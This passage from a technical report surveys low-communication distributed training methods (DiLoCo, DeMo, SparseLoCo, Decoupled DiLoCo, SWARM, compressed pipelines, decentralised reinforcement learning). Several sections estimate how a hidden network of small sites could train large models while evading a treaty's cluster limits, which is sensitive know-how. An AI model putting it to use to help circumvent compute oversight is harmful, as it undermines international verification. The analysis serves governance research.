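| Round 2: stored | 9 | 0 | −4 | 2 |

The site picks weight 2 in the second round because the store still held that weight's first change. For every weight, the amounts sent and stored add up to what local training produced (17, 12, −4 and 2). Without the store, the site would have sent 8 for weight 1 in both rounds, and weight 2 might never have changed, although training pushed it by 6 each time.

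Error feedback delays changes, so some arrive after the model they were computed for has changed. Sarfi and colleagues multiply the store of unsent changes by 0.95 each round to make old changes fade. The store needs one extra number per weight, but a site can move it out of the chips' fast memory while the chips compute.

### What DisTrO claimed

In August 2024, Nous Research announced DisTrO, a family of optimisers that exchange a little data at every training step. In *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024) claimed that the optimisers cut communication by "four to five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 10,000 to 100,000) and train as well as the standard method.

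Their one reported experiment shows a much smaller reduction. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter Llama 2-style model on 105 billion tokens, using 32 H100s, each holding a full copy of the model. The data each chip received per step fell from 74.4 GB to 86.8 MB, a factor of 857. They mention preliminary tests that reached factors of 1,000 to 3,000 in pre-training and 10,000 in fine-tuning, but give no results for them.

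Even the 857-fold reduction depends on a generous baseline, in which each chip receives a complete 16-bit gradient from each of the other 31 chips, or 74.4 GB in total. Standard software adds the gradients up along the way, so each chip receives only about twice the size of one gradient, or 4.7 GB. Compared with that, DisTrO cut the data received by a factor of about 54. It reduces the data sent much more, because a chip needs to upload only 2.8 MB per step if a server passes its message on to the others.

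The DisTrO model finished with a lower training error than the model trained the standard way (2.373 against 2.449) and scored higher on five of six common tests. Its training run took 19.8 hours, compared with 17.1 for standard training.

Peng and colleagues also calculated that a home connection, with 100 Mbps down and 10 Mbps up, would need about seven seconds per exchange. Each step in their experiment took under three seconds, so on that connection the chips would have been idle most of the time.

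The preliminary report on DisTrO didn't describe the method. The team said it didn't fully understand why DisTrO worked and didn't know whether the saving would grow or shrink with larger models. Models with fewer than 1.2 billion parameters trained less reliably.

### How DeMo works

DisTrO builds on an algorithm called DeMo (Decoupled Momentum Optimization), according to VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model using machines distributed*. *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm in full.

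Momentum here means a running total of past gradients. In standard training, the sites first average their gradients, so they all have the same momentum. In DeMo each site keeps its own momentum, built only from its own gradients, and shares a small part of it. One step goes as follows:

1. Each site adds its new gradient to its momentum.
2. It cuts the momentum into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers and applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG image compression also uses. The transform rewrites the 4,096 numbers in a block as the strengths of 4,096 fixed wave patterns, without losing anything.
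3. It sends the strengths of the k strongest patterns in each block.
4. It subtracts what it sent from its own momentum.
5. Every site combines the messages, reverses the transform and moves each weight by a small fixed amount in the direction the result indicates.

The momentum left over after step 4 also serves as the error-feedback store, so DeMo needs no extra memory for one. Each site sends the fast-changing patterns, which have built up most since it last sent them, and keeps the slow-changing ones until they have grown large enough to be chosen. When Peng and colleagues left out the subtraction, the sites kept sending nearly the same patterns and the model trained worse. Subtracting a fifth of what was sent worked better than subtracting all of it.

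The transform lets each number sent shift thousands of weights slightly, whereas a plain top-k message would change a few weights a lot. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), which combines DeMo with DiLoCo, treats it as a fast substitute for the ideal transform, which would take too long to compute for large models. The substitute's benefit may be small, however, since Sarfi and colleagues found that removing it raised DeMo's error only from 2.83 to 2.87, provided the sites still chose entries block by block.

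### What the DeMo tests showed

Peng and colleagues trained models with about 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using 64 H100s. With k = 8, training the smaller model required sending 7.5 MB per step instead of 637 MB, 85 times less. With k = 16, training the larger one required sending 55 MB instead of 2,417 MB, 44 times less. Both scored slightly higher than models trained with the standard method on all three tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

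Sending 8 numbers out of 4,096 should make the data far more than 85 times smaller. The reported sizes work out to about 12 bytes per number sent, so positions and high-precision values probably take up most of the message. Combining DeMo with more compact encoding should therefore save considerably more.

The comparison with standard training is weaker than it looks. Peng and colleagues didn't fully search for the best settings for standard training in these long runs, because that would have cost too much. When they did search, on shorter runs, DeMo did worse than standard training after the same number of steps. They also prove that DeMo converges, but the proof uses a momentum coefficient that shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, whereas the values that worked best in practice were 0.995 and 0.999.

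DiLoCo reduces the data that sites exchange by sending full-sized messages rarely, and lets its replicas drift apart. DeMo instead sends a tiny message at every step and keeps the replicas identical. But much of each gradient arrives late, and no site can start a step until it has received the results of the previous one.

It is unclear whether DeMo or DiLoCo trains better. In tests with eight workers, Peng and colleagues got lower error from DeMo than from DiLoCo at similar compression. Sarfi and colleagues found the reverse, also with eight workers. Both teams were promoting their own methods.

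DeMo also shrinks downloads less as the number of sites grows, because each site picks different patterns and every site has to download all the others' choices. With eight workers and k = 32, it cuts uploads by a factor of 128 but downloads by only a factor of 16. Peng and colleagues intend it for a small number of data centres. They also describe a version in which a central server adds up the messages and sends back only the direction in which each weight should move. That takes one bit per weight however many sites there are, which is still a lot for a large model.

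### SparseLoCo

Sites should save the most data by exchanging updates rarely and sending little each time. Sarfi and colleagues first tried simply applying top-k selection to DiLoCo's outer gradients, so that only the largest entries were sent. Model quality fell sharply at high compression, with or without error feedback. They suspect that DiLoCo's outer momentum carries those few large entries into later rounds, where they outweigh everything else.

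Their method, SparseLoCo, drops the outer momentum. Each site does its H local steps as in DiLoCo and computes its outer gradient Δ. It then updates its store e:

e = 0.95 × (old e) + Δ

sent = the largest entries of e, rounded to 2 bits

new e = e − sent

The sites average what they sent and subtract the average, times an outer learning rate, from the shared weights.

The store can replace momentum because both are running totals of past differences. In the team's tests, DiLoCo reached an error of 2.760, which rose to 2.868 without its outer momentum. Giving each site its own momentum is mathematically the same as DiLoCo and gave 2.759. Removing the largest quarter of that momentum after every round, much as error feedback would, gave 2.761.

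This also explains why sending more data can make the model worse. When a site sends nearly everything, it empties its store and is left with DiLoCo without momentum. The error is lowest at some intermediate amount, because sending too little leaves the other sites without enough information.

Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas. The table shows the total data each site sent, calculated by multiplying their message sizes by the number of exchanges.

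| Method | Size of one message | Exchanges | Total sent per site | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, H = 15, 8-bit | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, 0.78% of entries | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15, 3.12% of entries | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15, 0.78% of entries | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

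SparseLoCo nearly matched standard training while exchanging almost 900 times less data. It also came close to standard training on a small mixture-of-experts model (2.741 against 2.739), where DiLoCo did worse (2.803).

However, the savings from rare exchange and from sparse exchange don't simply multiply. SparseLoCo's error was lowest when sites sent about 3 per cent of the entries with 15 training steps between exchanges (H = 15), 12.5 per cent at H = 50 and 25 per cent at H = 100. All three work out to 0.2 to 0.25 per cent of the model per training step, so longer gaps saved hardly any data at these settings. The error still rose from 2.70 to 2.78 and then 2.82. A state with very slow lines could combine a long gap with a very sparse message, but both would make the model worse.

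### The 146-fold figure

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026, *Covenant-72B*) used the highest compression of any large run when they trained a 72-billion-parameter model with SparseLoCo at H = 30. Each site sent 64 entries from every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That makes 896 bits per block, or 0.22 bits per weight, a 146-fold reduction from 32-bit numbers and a 73-fold reduction from 16-bit numbers.

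Lidin and colleagues found the model competitive with centrally trained ones of similar size but acknowledge that the comparisons are not fully controlled. Nobody has trained the same model on the same data without compression, so the quality loss at this scale is unknown. Rahman assumes 150-fold compression with a 1 per cent compute penalty.

The small-scale tests give that assumption some support when the gaps are short. With the same 64 entries per block and eight replicas, the error was 2.74 at H = 15, slightly better than DiLoCo's 2.76. At H = 50 it was 2.89 against 2.81, and at H = 100 it was 3.02 against 2.87. Compression therefore probably adds little error up to about H = 30 and clearly more beyond that.

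Two other methods are related to SparseLoCo. CocktailSGD, from 2023, combined several kinds of compression with error feedback to fine-tune models over 500 Mbps links, exchanging data at every step. MuLoCo, from 2025, keeps DiLoCo's schedule but replaces AdamW inside each site with the newer optimiser Muon. MuLoCo can also round the exchanged data to 2 bits, but needs extra memory for error feedback on top of its momentum.

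### A link budget

Whether chips have to wait for the network depends on two times. One is how long a site takes to send its update:

sending time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ (compression × bandwidth)

Each site computes for H × the time per step between exchanges, where H is the number of steps. If training continues during the exchange, as in Streaming DiLoCo, the chips wait only when sending takes longer than computing. If training stops, they wait for the whole exchange.

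For a model with 100 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers and a 100 Mbps line, one uncompressed transfer takes 100 billion × 16 ÷ 100 million = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Compressing it 150 times cuts this to about 107 seconds. The 146-fold compression in *Covenant-72B* is measured against 32-bit numbers, so at that ratio the transfer would take about 219 seconds.

Suppose the site has the computing power of 16 H100s, running at half their peak 8-bit speed, and processes 393,000 tokens per step, as each site did in the Covenant run. Each step then requires 6 × 100 billion × 393,000 FLOP, which takes about 15 seconds. With H = 30, a round of computing lasts about 450 seconds.

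| Data to transfer at 100 Mbps | Time | Share of time spent computing, H = 30, training stops to send | H needed so that chips never wait, training continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, uncompressed | 4.4 hours | 3% | 1,067 |
| 2-bit numbers | 33 minutes | 18% | 134 |
| 16-bit numbers, compressed 150 times | 107 seconds | 81% | 8 |
| SparseLoCo message as in Covenant-72B | 219 seconds | 67% | 15 |
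| Seven SparseLoCo messages from other sites | 26 minutes | 23% | 103 |

DeMo would have only one 15-second step to finish each upload, but with k = 4 and the 12 bytes per number used in the published tests, it would take 94 seconds.

For an ordinary model, the ratio of sending time to computing time doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because doubling the parameters doubles both times. A faster site needs a faster link, so the small sites that an evader would have to use under a treaty's cluster limit are easier to connect than large ones. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train this way, because all their weights need updating even though each token uses only some of them. For DeepSeek-V3, sending takes about 18 times as long relative to computing as it would for an ordinary model.

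The last row of the table matters most for a network with many sites. The formula covers one upload, but a site also has to download what the others sent. With 20 sites, each Covenant participant had to download 19 messages of about 2 GB every round. Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds and that the connection never exceeded 500 Mb/s down and 110 Mb/s up. At those speeds, the download alone would take about ten minutes. The reported time and speeds would be consistent if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would mean a link of up to 4 Gbps. If so, the run is weak evidence that sites could train together over 100 Mbps lines.

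Rahman's simulator appears to assume that each site's download is the same size as its upload, whatever the number of sites. The values of H it uses for a 160-billion-parameter model fit this assumption. They are 19 at 100 Mbps in both directions and 20 at average US speeds, both with 34 sites, and 25 at average Chinese speeds, with 38 sites. If each of 34 sites had to download 33 separate SparseLoCo messages, the exchange would take over three hours at 100 Mbps. A server that sent back one bit per weight, as in DeMo, would reduce this to about 27 minutes. A server could also compress the combined update again, with some further loss of quality. Otherwise the sites would need much faster downloads, which a state could probably buy.

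## What happens when sites fail, differ, or are too small to hold the model?

The link budget assumes that every site is always running, that all sites work at the same speed, and that each can hold a full copy of the model. A network of small sites would probably break all of these assumptions at some point. Researchers have workable ways to handle failures and unequal speeds, though they have tested them mostly in simulations and on small models. Memory is the harder problem, because splitting one copy of the model across sites requires the constant traffic that DiLoCo avoids.

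### Why one late site stops the rest

In both DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, no site can receive the average update until every site has sent its own. If one site needs 60 seconds for a round that the others finish in 50, the others wait 10 seconds every round. If a site goes offline, the run stops until the site returns or the operators restart without it.

A lockstep run is more likely to stop as the number of sites grows. Suppose a network has 34 sites, as in one of Rahman's simulated runs, and each is without power or a connection 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All 34 are up together 0.99^34, or 71 per cent, of the time. A lockstep run would be stopped for the other 29 per cent.

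Very large data centres have the same problem with individual chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Developers therefore use "elastic" training, in which the software drops the group of chips containing the faulty one and continues with the rest. But the whole cluster idles for tens of seconds during each change.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

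Google designed *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, published in April 2026, so that no site ever waits for another. It calls the sites learners. A central program, the syncer, holds the shared weights and runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips. The model is in 24 fragments, and each fragment synchronises once every 24 steps, so one is due at every step:

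1. Each learner trains on its own data without pausing. After every step, it reports to the syncer how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits for reports from a minimum number of learners, the quorum. Google mostly used a quorum of one.
3. The syncer then waits a little longer, for a grace window of up to one training step, so that more learners can take part.
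4. It collects the fragment from every learner that reported, takes a weighted average of their changes and applies the usual outer step with Nesterov momentum.
5. It sends the new fragment to all learners. Each one overwrites its own version and trains on.

The grace window adds no training time because the learners keep computing during each exchange, which may take up to two steps. The window uses only part of the spare time, which is two step times minus the time needed to reach the quorum and synchronise.

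The weight of a learner's contribution is its number of tokens multiplied by its tokens per step. Suppose learner A processes 1,000 tokens in 10 steps. Learner B is as large as A but half as fast, so it processes 500 tokens in 5 steps and gets half of A's weight. Learner C takes 10 steps but processes only 50 tokens in each, so it gets a quarter of A's weight, even though it processes as many tokens as B. B gets more weight than C because gradients from larger batches are less noisy.

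Averaging also shrinks the outer step as learners join. Google found that the learners' outer gradients were almost at right angles to one another, and the average of eight such gradients is only about a third as long as each one (1/√8). Google's remedy was to average the lengths and directions separately and then multiply the results. With 16 learners, this raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text tests and from 28.2 to 33.6 on image tests.

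A learner that has been offline briefly can resume with its old weights, and the normal cycle updates them within 24 steps. A new learner, or one that has lost its weights, must copy them from another learner, along with AdamW's two running averages for each weight. Google allows 24 steps for this before the other learners have to wait. In the link-budget example, with a 100-billion-parameter model and 15-second steps, that is six minutes, but copying the weights and averages as 16-bit numbers over a 100 Mbps line would take about 13 hours. A hidden network could therefore recover from short outages much more easily than it could replace a site.

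Google's design also uses less advanced compression than SparseLoCo. Rounding the outer gradients to 4 bits raised the error on held-out text by 0.09 per cent, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32 per cent. Sarfi and colleagues got 2-bit rounding to work with error feedback, which Google's test didn't include. Google's team suggests trying more advanced compression but hasn't combined its design with anything close to the 150-fold reduction that Rahman assumes.

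### What Google's tests showed

Google measured the share of allotted chip time that went into useful training steps, which it calls goodput. A program simulated clusters of up to 2.4 million chips, drawing random chip failures at a rate of one per chip per year, along with random repair times. The team then trained models on the order of a thousand real chips and shrank the batch whenever the simulated cluster would have lost part of its capacity.

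| Simulated chips | Standard training | Elastic training | Decoupled, 2 learners | Decoupled, 8 learners | Decoupled, 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 70% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 54% | 80% | 86% |

With 1.2 million chips, a run with eight learners spent 88 per cent of its time usefully, against 58 per cent for elastic training. Elastic training also reaches 88 per cent on 150,000 chips, an eighth as many. Google's rule of thumb is that a run with M learners wastes about as much time as an elastic run on a cluster M times smaller, because a failure stops only one learner.

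We can infer little from these gains about a hidden network. Thirty-four sites of 16 chips have 544 chips, and at the same failure rate one chip would fail about every 16 hours. Elastic training would lose almost nothing to failures that rare. A hidden network would benefit mainly from not having to wait for sites with power cuts, broken lines or slower chips, but the goodput simulations didn't model lines that go down.

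Model quality held up well under Decoupled DiLoCo. Google trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens using Decoupled DiLoCo and again using elastic training. Under the failures of a 1.2-million-chip cluster, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 on seven text tests and 58.6 on seven image tests, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for elastic training. After further training to follow instructions, the decoupled models did better on a mathematics test but about 3 points worse on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, so the two methods probably aren't fully equivalent.

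Google also ran eight learners on a mix of two types of its TPU chips. The slowest learners were 18 per cent behind the fastest, and the team added another 10 per cent of random variation. The model had 2 billion parameters and trained on 26 billion tokens:

| Setting | Useful time | Text average | Image average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all 8 learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Quorum of 1, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
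| Quorum of 1, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

With a quorum of one and no grace window, the syncer usually updated the shared weights using only one learner's data. Updates were more frequent, but quality dropped sharply. Adding the grace window brought enough learners into each update to restore quality without any idle time.

The method matched standard training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters and on two mixture-of-experts models. Going from 8 to 16 learners without failures left the average text score unchanged but lowered the average image score from 37.6 to 33.6. The 2-billion-parameter model scored slightly below standard training after 26 billion tokens (54.4 against 55.1 on text) and slightly above it after 1.3 trillion (64.9 against 64.5), which is far more tokens than is efficient for a model that size. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with learners spread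 across the United States.

### Mixing instead of averaging

All sites depend on a single syncer, which someone could find or switch off. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), from Pluralis Research, needs no central program and doesn't require the sites to agree exactly.

Without a server, sites usually average by passing partial sums around a ring, and one broken link can force the whole exchange to restart. In gossip averaging, the sites pair off at random and each pair averages its numbers. One round removes somewhat more than half of the squared differences between the sites' numbers, and a failed exchange only leaves two sites with different numbers for a little longer.

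Pluralis splits synchronisation into two kinds of mixing. At the end of a round, each site has slightly different weights and immediately starts training from them. While they train, the sites mix those starting weights over the network. After its H local steps, each site may also mix its outer gradient with a partner's, which interrupts training. It then applies the outer gradient to the mixed starting weights. Each site's update builds on its own latest weights, so it is noisier than in DiLoCo but never out of date.

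For a simplified case, the team proves that the average squared distance between two sites is at most 2η²σ²HF, where η is the inner learning rate, σ² the noise in the gradients and

F = 1 + ρ₂/(1 − ρ₁)

Here ρ₁ is the share of squared disagreement that remains after mixing the starting weights, and ρ₂ is the share that remains after mixing the outer gradients. ρ is 0 for exact averaging and 1 for no mixing. Averaging the starting weights exactly without mixing the outer gradients gives F = 2, twice the value for ordinary DiLoCo. If the sites mix the starting weights too weakly, ρ₁ approaches 1 and nothing limits how far they drift apart.

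The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight single-chip sites with H = 100, and simulated what share of their time the chips would spend computing at two link speeds. It used no compression.

| Method | Perplexity after 30 billion tokens | Time computing, 100 Mbps | Time computing, 200 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data-parallel | 14.85 | 1% | 1% |
| DiLoCo | 15.52 | 36% | 53% |
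| Average the starting weights only | 15.91 | 56% | 100% |
| Average the starting weights, pair up outer gradients | 15.60 | 36% | 66% |
| Pair up both | 15.83 | 49% | 66% |

Nearly doubling the useful time at 200 Mbps made perplexity 2.5 per cent worse than DiLoCo's, which was itself 4.5 per cent worse than standard training's. In simulations where 5 per cent of exchanges failed, DiLoCo lost useful time at every link speed, while mixing in pairs was unaffected.

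The trade-off gets worse with more sites. With 16 sites sharing the same total batch, perplexity after 10 billion tokens was 19.99 for DiLoCo, 21.39 when the sites averaged only the starting weights, and 22.24 when they paired up for everything. Pairing would suit a hidden network because each site downloads from only one partner at a time and the network needs no ring or server. But 11 per cent higher perplexity at 16 sites is a bad sign for 34 or 100.

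### Sites of very different speeds

If sites send their updates whenever they finish, a slow site is always working from old weights. *HeLoCo* (Al Asif, Diem and colleagues, 2026) tested five workers that took between 0.74 and 7.5 seconds per step. The fastest supplied 58 per cent of all updates, and the two slowest together supplied 12 per cent. By the time an update from one of the two slowest arrived, the shared model had typically changed 14 to 17 times.

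HeLoCo corrects late updates instead of discarding them or shrinking them uniformly. It compares each weight matrix in the update with the corresponding matrix in the outer momentum, which tracks the direction the shared model has been moving. If the two point roughly the same way, HeLoCo leaves the update matrix unchanged. If the update matrix points partly backwards, HeLoCo removes some of the backward component and keeps the rest. If the two are nearly at right angles, it turns the update matrix slightly towards the momentum without changing its length. Each worker also starts its local steps slightly ahead of the shared weights, using the momentum to estimate where they will soon be.

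Al Asif and colleagues report losses up to 7.5 per cent lower than asynchronous DiLoCo with ordinary momentum and up to 22.1 per cent lower than synchronous DiLoCo when speeds differ most. The gain was much smaller against the best earlier correction, which adjusts the whole update at once. The final training loss was 7.35 against that method's 7.41 with similar data at every site, and 7.91 against 7.96 with different languages at each. The model, TinyGPT, was very small and seems to have learned little, since its losses were above 7, while the models in the SparseLoCo and LACCO tests reached 2.5 to 3.

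Such corrections matter most for volunteers, whose machines nobody can standardise. A state could install the same chips everywhere or give slower sites fewer steps per round. Al Asif and colleagues tried the second approach. It evened out the workers' contributions to between 19 and 22 per cent each but didn't consistently improve the model.

### How large a model fits in a small site?

In all these methods, each site holds a full copy of the model. Training needs at least four numbers per parameter: the weight, its gradient and AdamW's two running averages. In 16-bit numbers, that is 8 bytes. A site with sixteen H100s has 1,280 GB of fast memory (80 GB per chip), enough for 160 billion parameters and nothing else. Using 32-bit numbers halves the limit. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would need about 5.4 terabytes in 16-bit numbers, more than the combined memory of four such sites.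 A rule that limits a cluster's memory, like the one MIRI added to its definition, therefore also caps the model's size.

A site can move part of this data to its servers' ordinary memory and fetch it when needed. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with splitting the model across machines, using older V100 chips. Using ordinary memory was faster for models with moderate-sized layers. With layers as wide as those of OpenAI's GPT-3, it took about 60 per cent longer and used up to 190 GB of ordinary memory per chip.

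Sites too small to hold the whole model can split one replica among them, which is called model sharding. Data centres routinely shard models, often by dividing every layer among many chips. According to *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), the resulting traffic is the main reason large-model training needs fast links. Over slow links, the practical choice is pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds a few consecutive layers.

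Suppose site A holds the first half of the layers and site B the second half. Site A runs the text through its layers and sends the results, called activations, to site B. For each token, these are a list of numbers as long as the model is wide. Site B finishes the prediction, compares it with the real text and works backwards through its own layers. It then sends back the gradient of the error with respect to the activations, which is just as large, and site A uses it to calculate the gradients for its own weights. Site A starts on the next batch while site B is still working on the previous one, so that it doesn't sit idle.

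This traffic grows with the number of tokens, because a pipeline must send the activations for every token. A DiLoCo site can reduce its traffic per token by processing more text between exchanges, but a pipeline can't.

### Why wider models suffer less

Doubling a model's width doubles how many numbers cross each boundary per token, but it roughly quadruples the computing per token because most weight matrices become four times as large. Computing per byte sent therefore about doubles. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law, because for square matrices communication grows with the square of the width and computing with its cube.

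They measured how busy a single V100 per site stayed at 500 Mbps, with and without a 100-millisecond round-trip delay, which is typical between continents:

| Model | Width | Time computing, no delay | Time computing, 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (BERT-base) | 768 | 18% | 3% |
| Medium | 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| GPT-3 scale | 12,288 | 82% | 60% |
| Medium, 3 layers per site, 8-bit activations | 4,096 | 90% | 72% |

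A hidden site with 16 H100s would be over a hundred times faster than a V100 and would need correspondingly faster links. If GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, were split between two such sites running at half their peak 8-bit speed, each site could process about 30,000 tokens per second. Sending 12,288 16-bit numbers for each token would take about 6 Gbps in each direction, sixty times the capacity of a 100 Mbps line.

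### What SWARM adds

Sharding also makes failures worse. If each site is up 99 per cent of the time, a replica spread across ten sites is complete about 90 per cent of the time. To tolerate failures, SWARM assigns several machines to each stage of the pipeline, all holding the same layers. Software sends each small batch to a machine in the next stage, choosing faster machines more often. If that machine doesn't respond, the batch goes to another in the same stage. Every few minutes, a machine from the least busy stage switches to the busiest stage and downloads that stage's weights.

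Ryabinin and colleagues replayed 32 hours of real machine departures and arrivals in a simulation. By the last hour, throughput had fallen to 45 per cent of the ideal without rebalancing, compared with 89 per cent when machines could move every five minutes.

They also trained a model for about four weeks on 400 cheap cloud machines with one weak T4 chip each, which the provider could withdraw at any time. Its learning curve resembled that of an ordinary run on 128 much faster A100s. However, the model had an unusual design in which 16 successive layers shared the same weights, so it had only 1 billion separate parameters but needed as much computing as a 13-billion-parameter model. This design allowed the network to reach 92 per cent of its best possible speed, compared with 46 per cent for a standard design.

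### Compressing activations

The compression methods for outer gradients don't work as well for activations. When a site rounds a gradient, error feedback can send the missing part next time. Activations belong to one piece of text, and the next site uses them at once, so a later correction is useless. The error also passes through all the remaining layers, and *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan et al., 2025) proves that it can grow exponentially with the number of layers. In the paper's tests at 100-fold compression, both sending only the largest entries and sending a low-rank approximation failed to train the model. Rounding can't reach that ratio, since a 16-bit number can shrink at most 16-fold.

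The method in Protocol Models changes the model so that its activations are easy to compress. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers for every token. The list starts as the token's embedding, the numbers that represent it, so after several layers it is the embedding plus the sum of the layers' outputs.

Ramasinghe and colleagues force every layer to write its output into the same small subspace, 40 directions out of 4,096. The sum of the layers' outputs therefore also lies in that subspace, and 40 numbers per token fully describe it. Every site stores a copy of the main embedding table, so the sending site can subtract the embedding and the receiving site can add it back. This cuts the data sent between sites about 100-fold. The gradients sent backwards compress in the same way, because only the part inside the subspace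 affects the earlier layers' weights.

The receiving site recovers the activations exactly, but the model has fewer directions available than it otherwise would. Ramasinghe and colleagues argue that this restriction does little harm because the matrices concerned drift towards a few directions during ordinary training anyway. They also let the subspace shift slightly every 500 steps.

In a simulation with 80 Mbps links, a 2-billion-parameter model trained at 592 tokens per second with compression and 36 without it. An uncompressed version with 100 Gbps links reached 603. After 12 hours, the compressed model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 23.01, compared with 23.08 for the one with 100 Gbps links. The team also spread an 8-billion-parameter model across 64 chips in four regions of North America, Europe and Asia, with links of 60 to 350 Mbps. It trained as fast as when all the chips were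 in one region, and 13 times faster than without compression.

Keeping the weights in the subspace adds only about 1 per cent to the time of a forward pass and around 400 MB of memory. The main uncertainty is whether the method works at larger scale. A very small model, with 640 million parameters, did slightly better than its uncompressed counterpart after training on an efficient number of tokens. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes pipeline training over slow links as "now well established", partly because of a public run that used this compression. Ramasinghe and colleagues tested the method only up to 8 billion parameters and a width of 4,096, with no more than two chips per layer.

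If 100-fold compression also worked at GPT-3's width, the two-site example would need about 60 Mbps each way, which would fit on a 100 Mbps line and leave some capacity for synchronising with other replicas. Each site would exchange updates only for its own half of the weights.

Mixture-of-experts models fare much worse. Holding DeepSeek-V3 would take at least five sites of 16 H100s each. Each token uses only about 37 billion of its parameters, so the sites would process around 350,000 tokens per second. Because the model's width is about 7,000, each boundary between sites would carry roughly 40 Gbps in each direction, or 400 Mbps after 100-fold compression. On 100 Mbps lines, the chips would be idle at least three-quarters of the time.

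## Is reinforcement learning easier to spread than pre-training?

Pre-training is hard to spread because every site has to send and receive updates for the whole model. Reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model practises on tasks, uses most of its chips to generate attempts at those tasks, which machines can do without exchanging anything with each other. Updating the weights still needs fast links, but it uses a minority of the chips.

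### One cycle

Prime Intellect ran the best-documented example in 2025. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe how it trained a 32-billion-parameter model with volunteers' machines. Each cycle had six steps:

1. The sites that generate attempts, called workers, load the latest weights they can get.
2. They write 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, or 4,096 attempts in all.
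3. Software scores the attempts. It checks a mathematical answer against the known one and runs tests on a computer program. A correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0.
4. The workers send the texts and scores to the trainer, a cluster with fast links.
5. The trainer compares each score with the average for the same problem and adjusts the weights to make better-than-average attempts more likely.
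6. The trainer sends out the new weights.

If 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem succeed, the average score is 0.25, so in the simplest version each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The trainer makes the word choices in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. INTELLECT-2's software discarded such groups, and the workers kept writing attempts until the trainer had a full batch of useful groups, which moved even more of the work to the workers.

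### What crosses the links

The texts are small. At 4 bytes per token, an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes about 40 kilobytes, and all 4,096 attempts take about 160 megabytes. A single 100 Mbps line could carry the whole batch in 13 seconds, and in practice the workers split the transfer among themselves.

The weights are much larger. INTELLECT-2's were 62 GB, and sending them to all workers through relay servers took 14 minutes on average, a rate of about 590 Mbps. But each worker downloads only one copy per cycle regardless of the number of workers, whereas in a compressed DiLoCo run without a central server, each site's downloads grow with the number of sites.

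On a slow 100 Mbps line, however, the same download would take 83 minutes. INTELLECT-2's trainer needed about 22 minutes per cycle, so it would have completed nearly four more cycles before the weights arrived.

Workers also need less memory. Generating text requires the weights and some working space, whereas training requires at least four numbers per weight. For a 32-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers, that is 64 GB plus working space for generation and at least 256 GB for training. According to Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, four consumer RTX 3090 graphics cards were enough to take part. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that a single Apple machine with 512 GB of memory can run the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which would require storing each weight in about 6 bits or fewer.

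### Why outdated weights do little harm

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, workers stop after each batch and wait for new weights. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they keep generating samples with the weights they have while the trainer prepares the next version. In INTELLECT-2, the workers' weights could lag the trainer's by two cycles, so sending new weights did not hold up the work.

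Late updates hurt pre-training, as the Delayed DiLoCo results showed. Late attempts are less of a problem in reinforcement learning. A correct solution to a maths problem remains correct whichever version of the model wrote it, and the trainer calculates the gradient afresh from its current weights. Late attempts do come from a slightly older model, but consecutive versions differ very little because the trainer takes small steps.

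Jaghouar and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With lags of up to four cycles, its scores rose just as they did without lag. The result is reassuring, but the model was about a twentieth of the size of INTELLECT-2, and the team says longer lags need more study.

The tolerance also depends on the training algorithm. Prime Intellect's later model, INTELLECT-3, used an explicit correction, which Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, describe. For every token in an attempt, the trainer calculates

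r = probability of the token under the current weights ÷ probability when the worker wrote it

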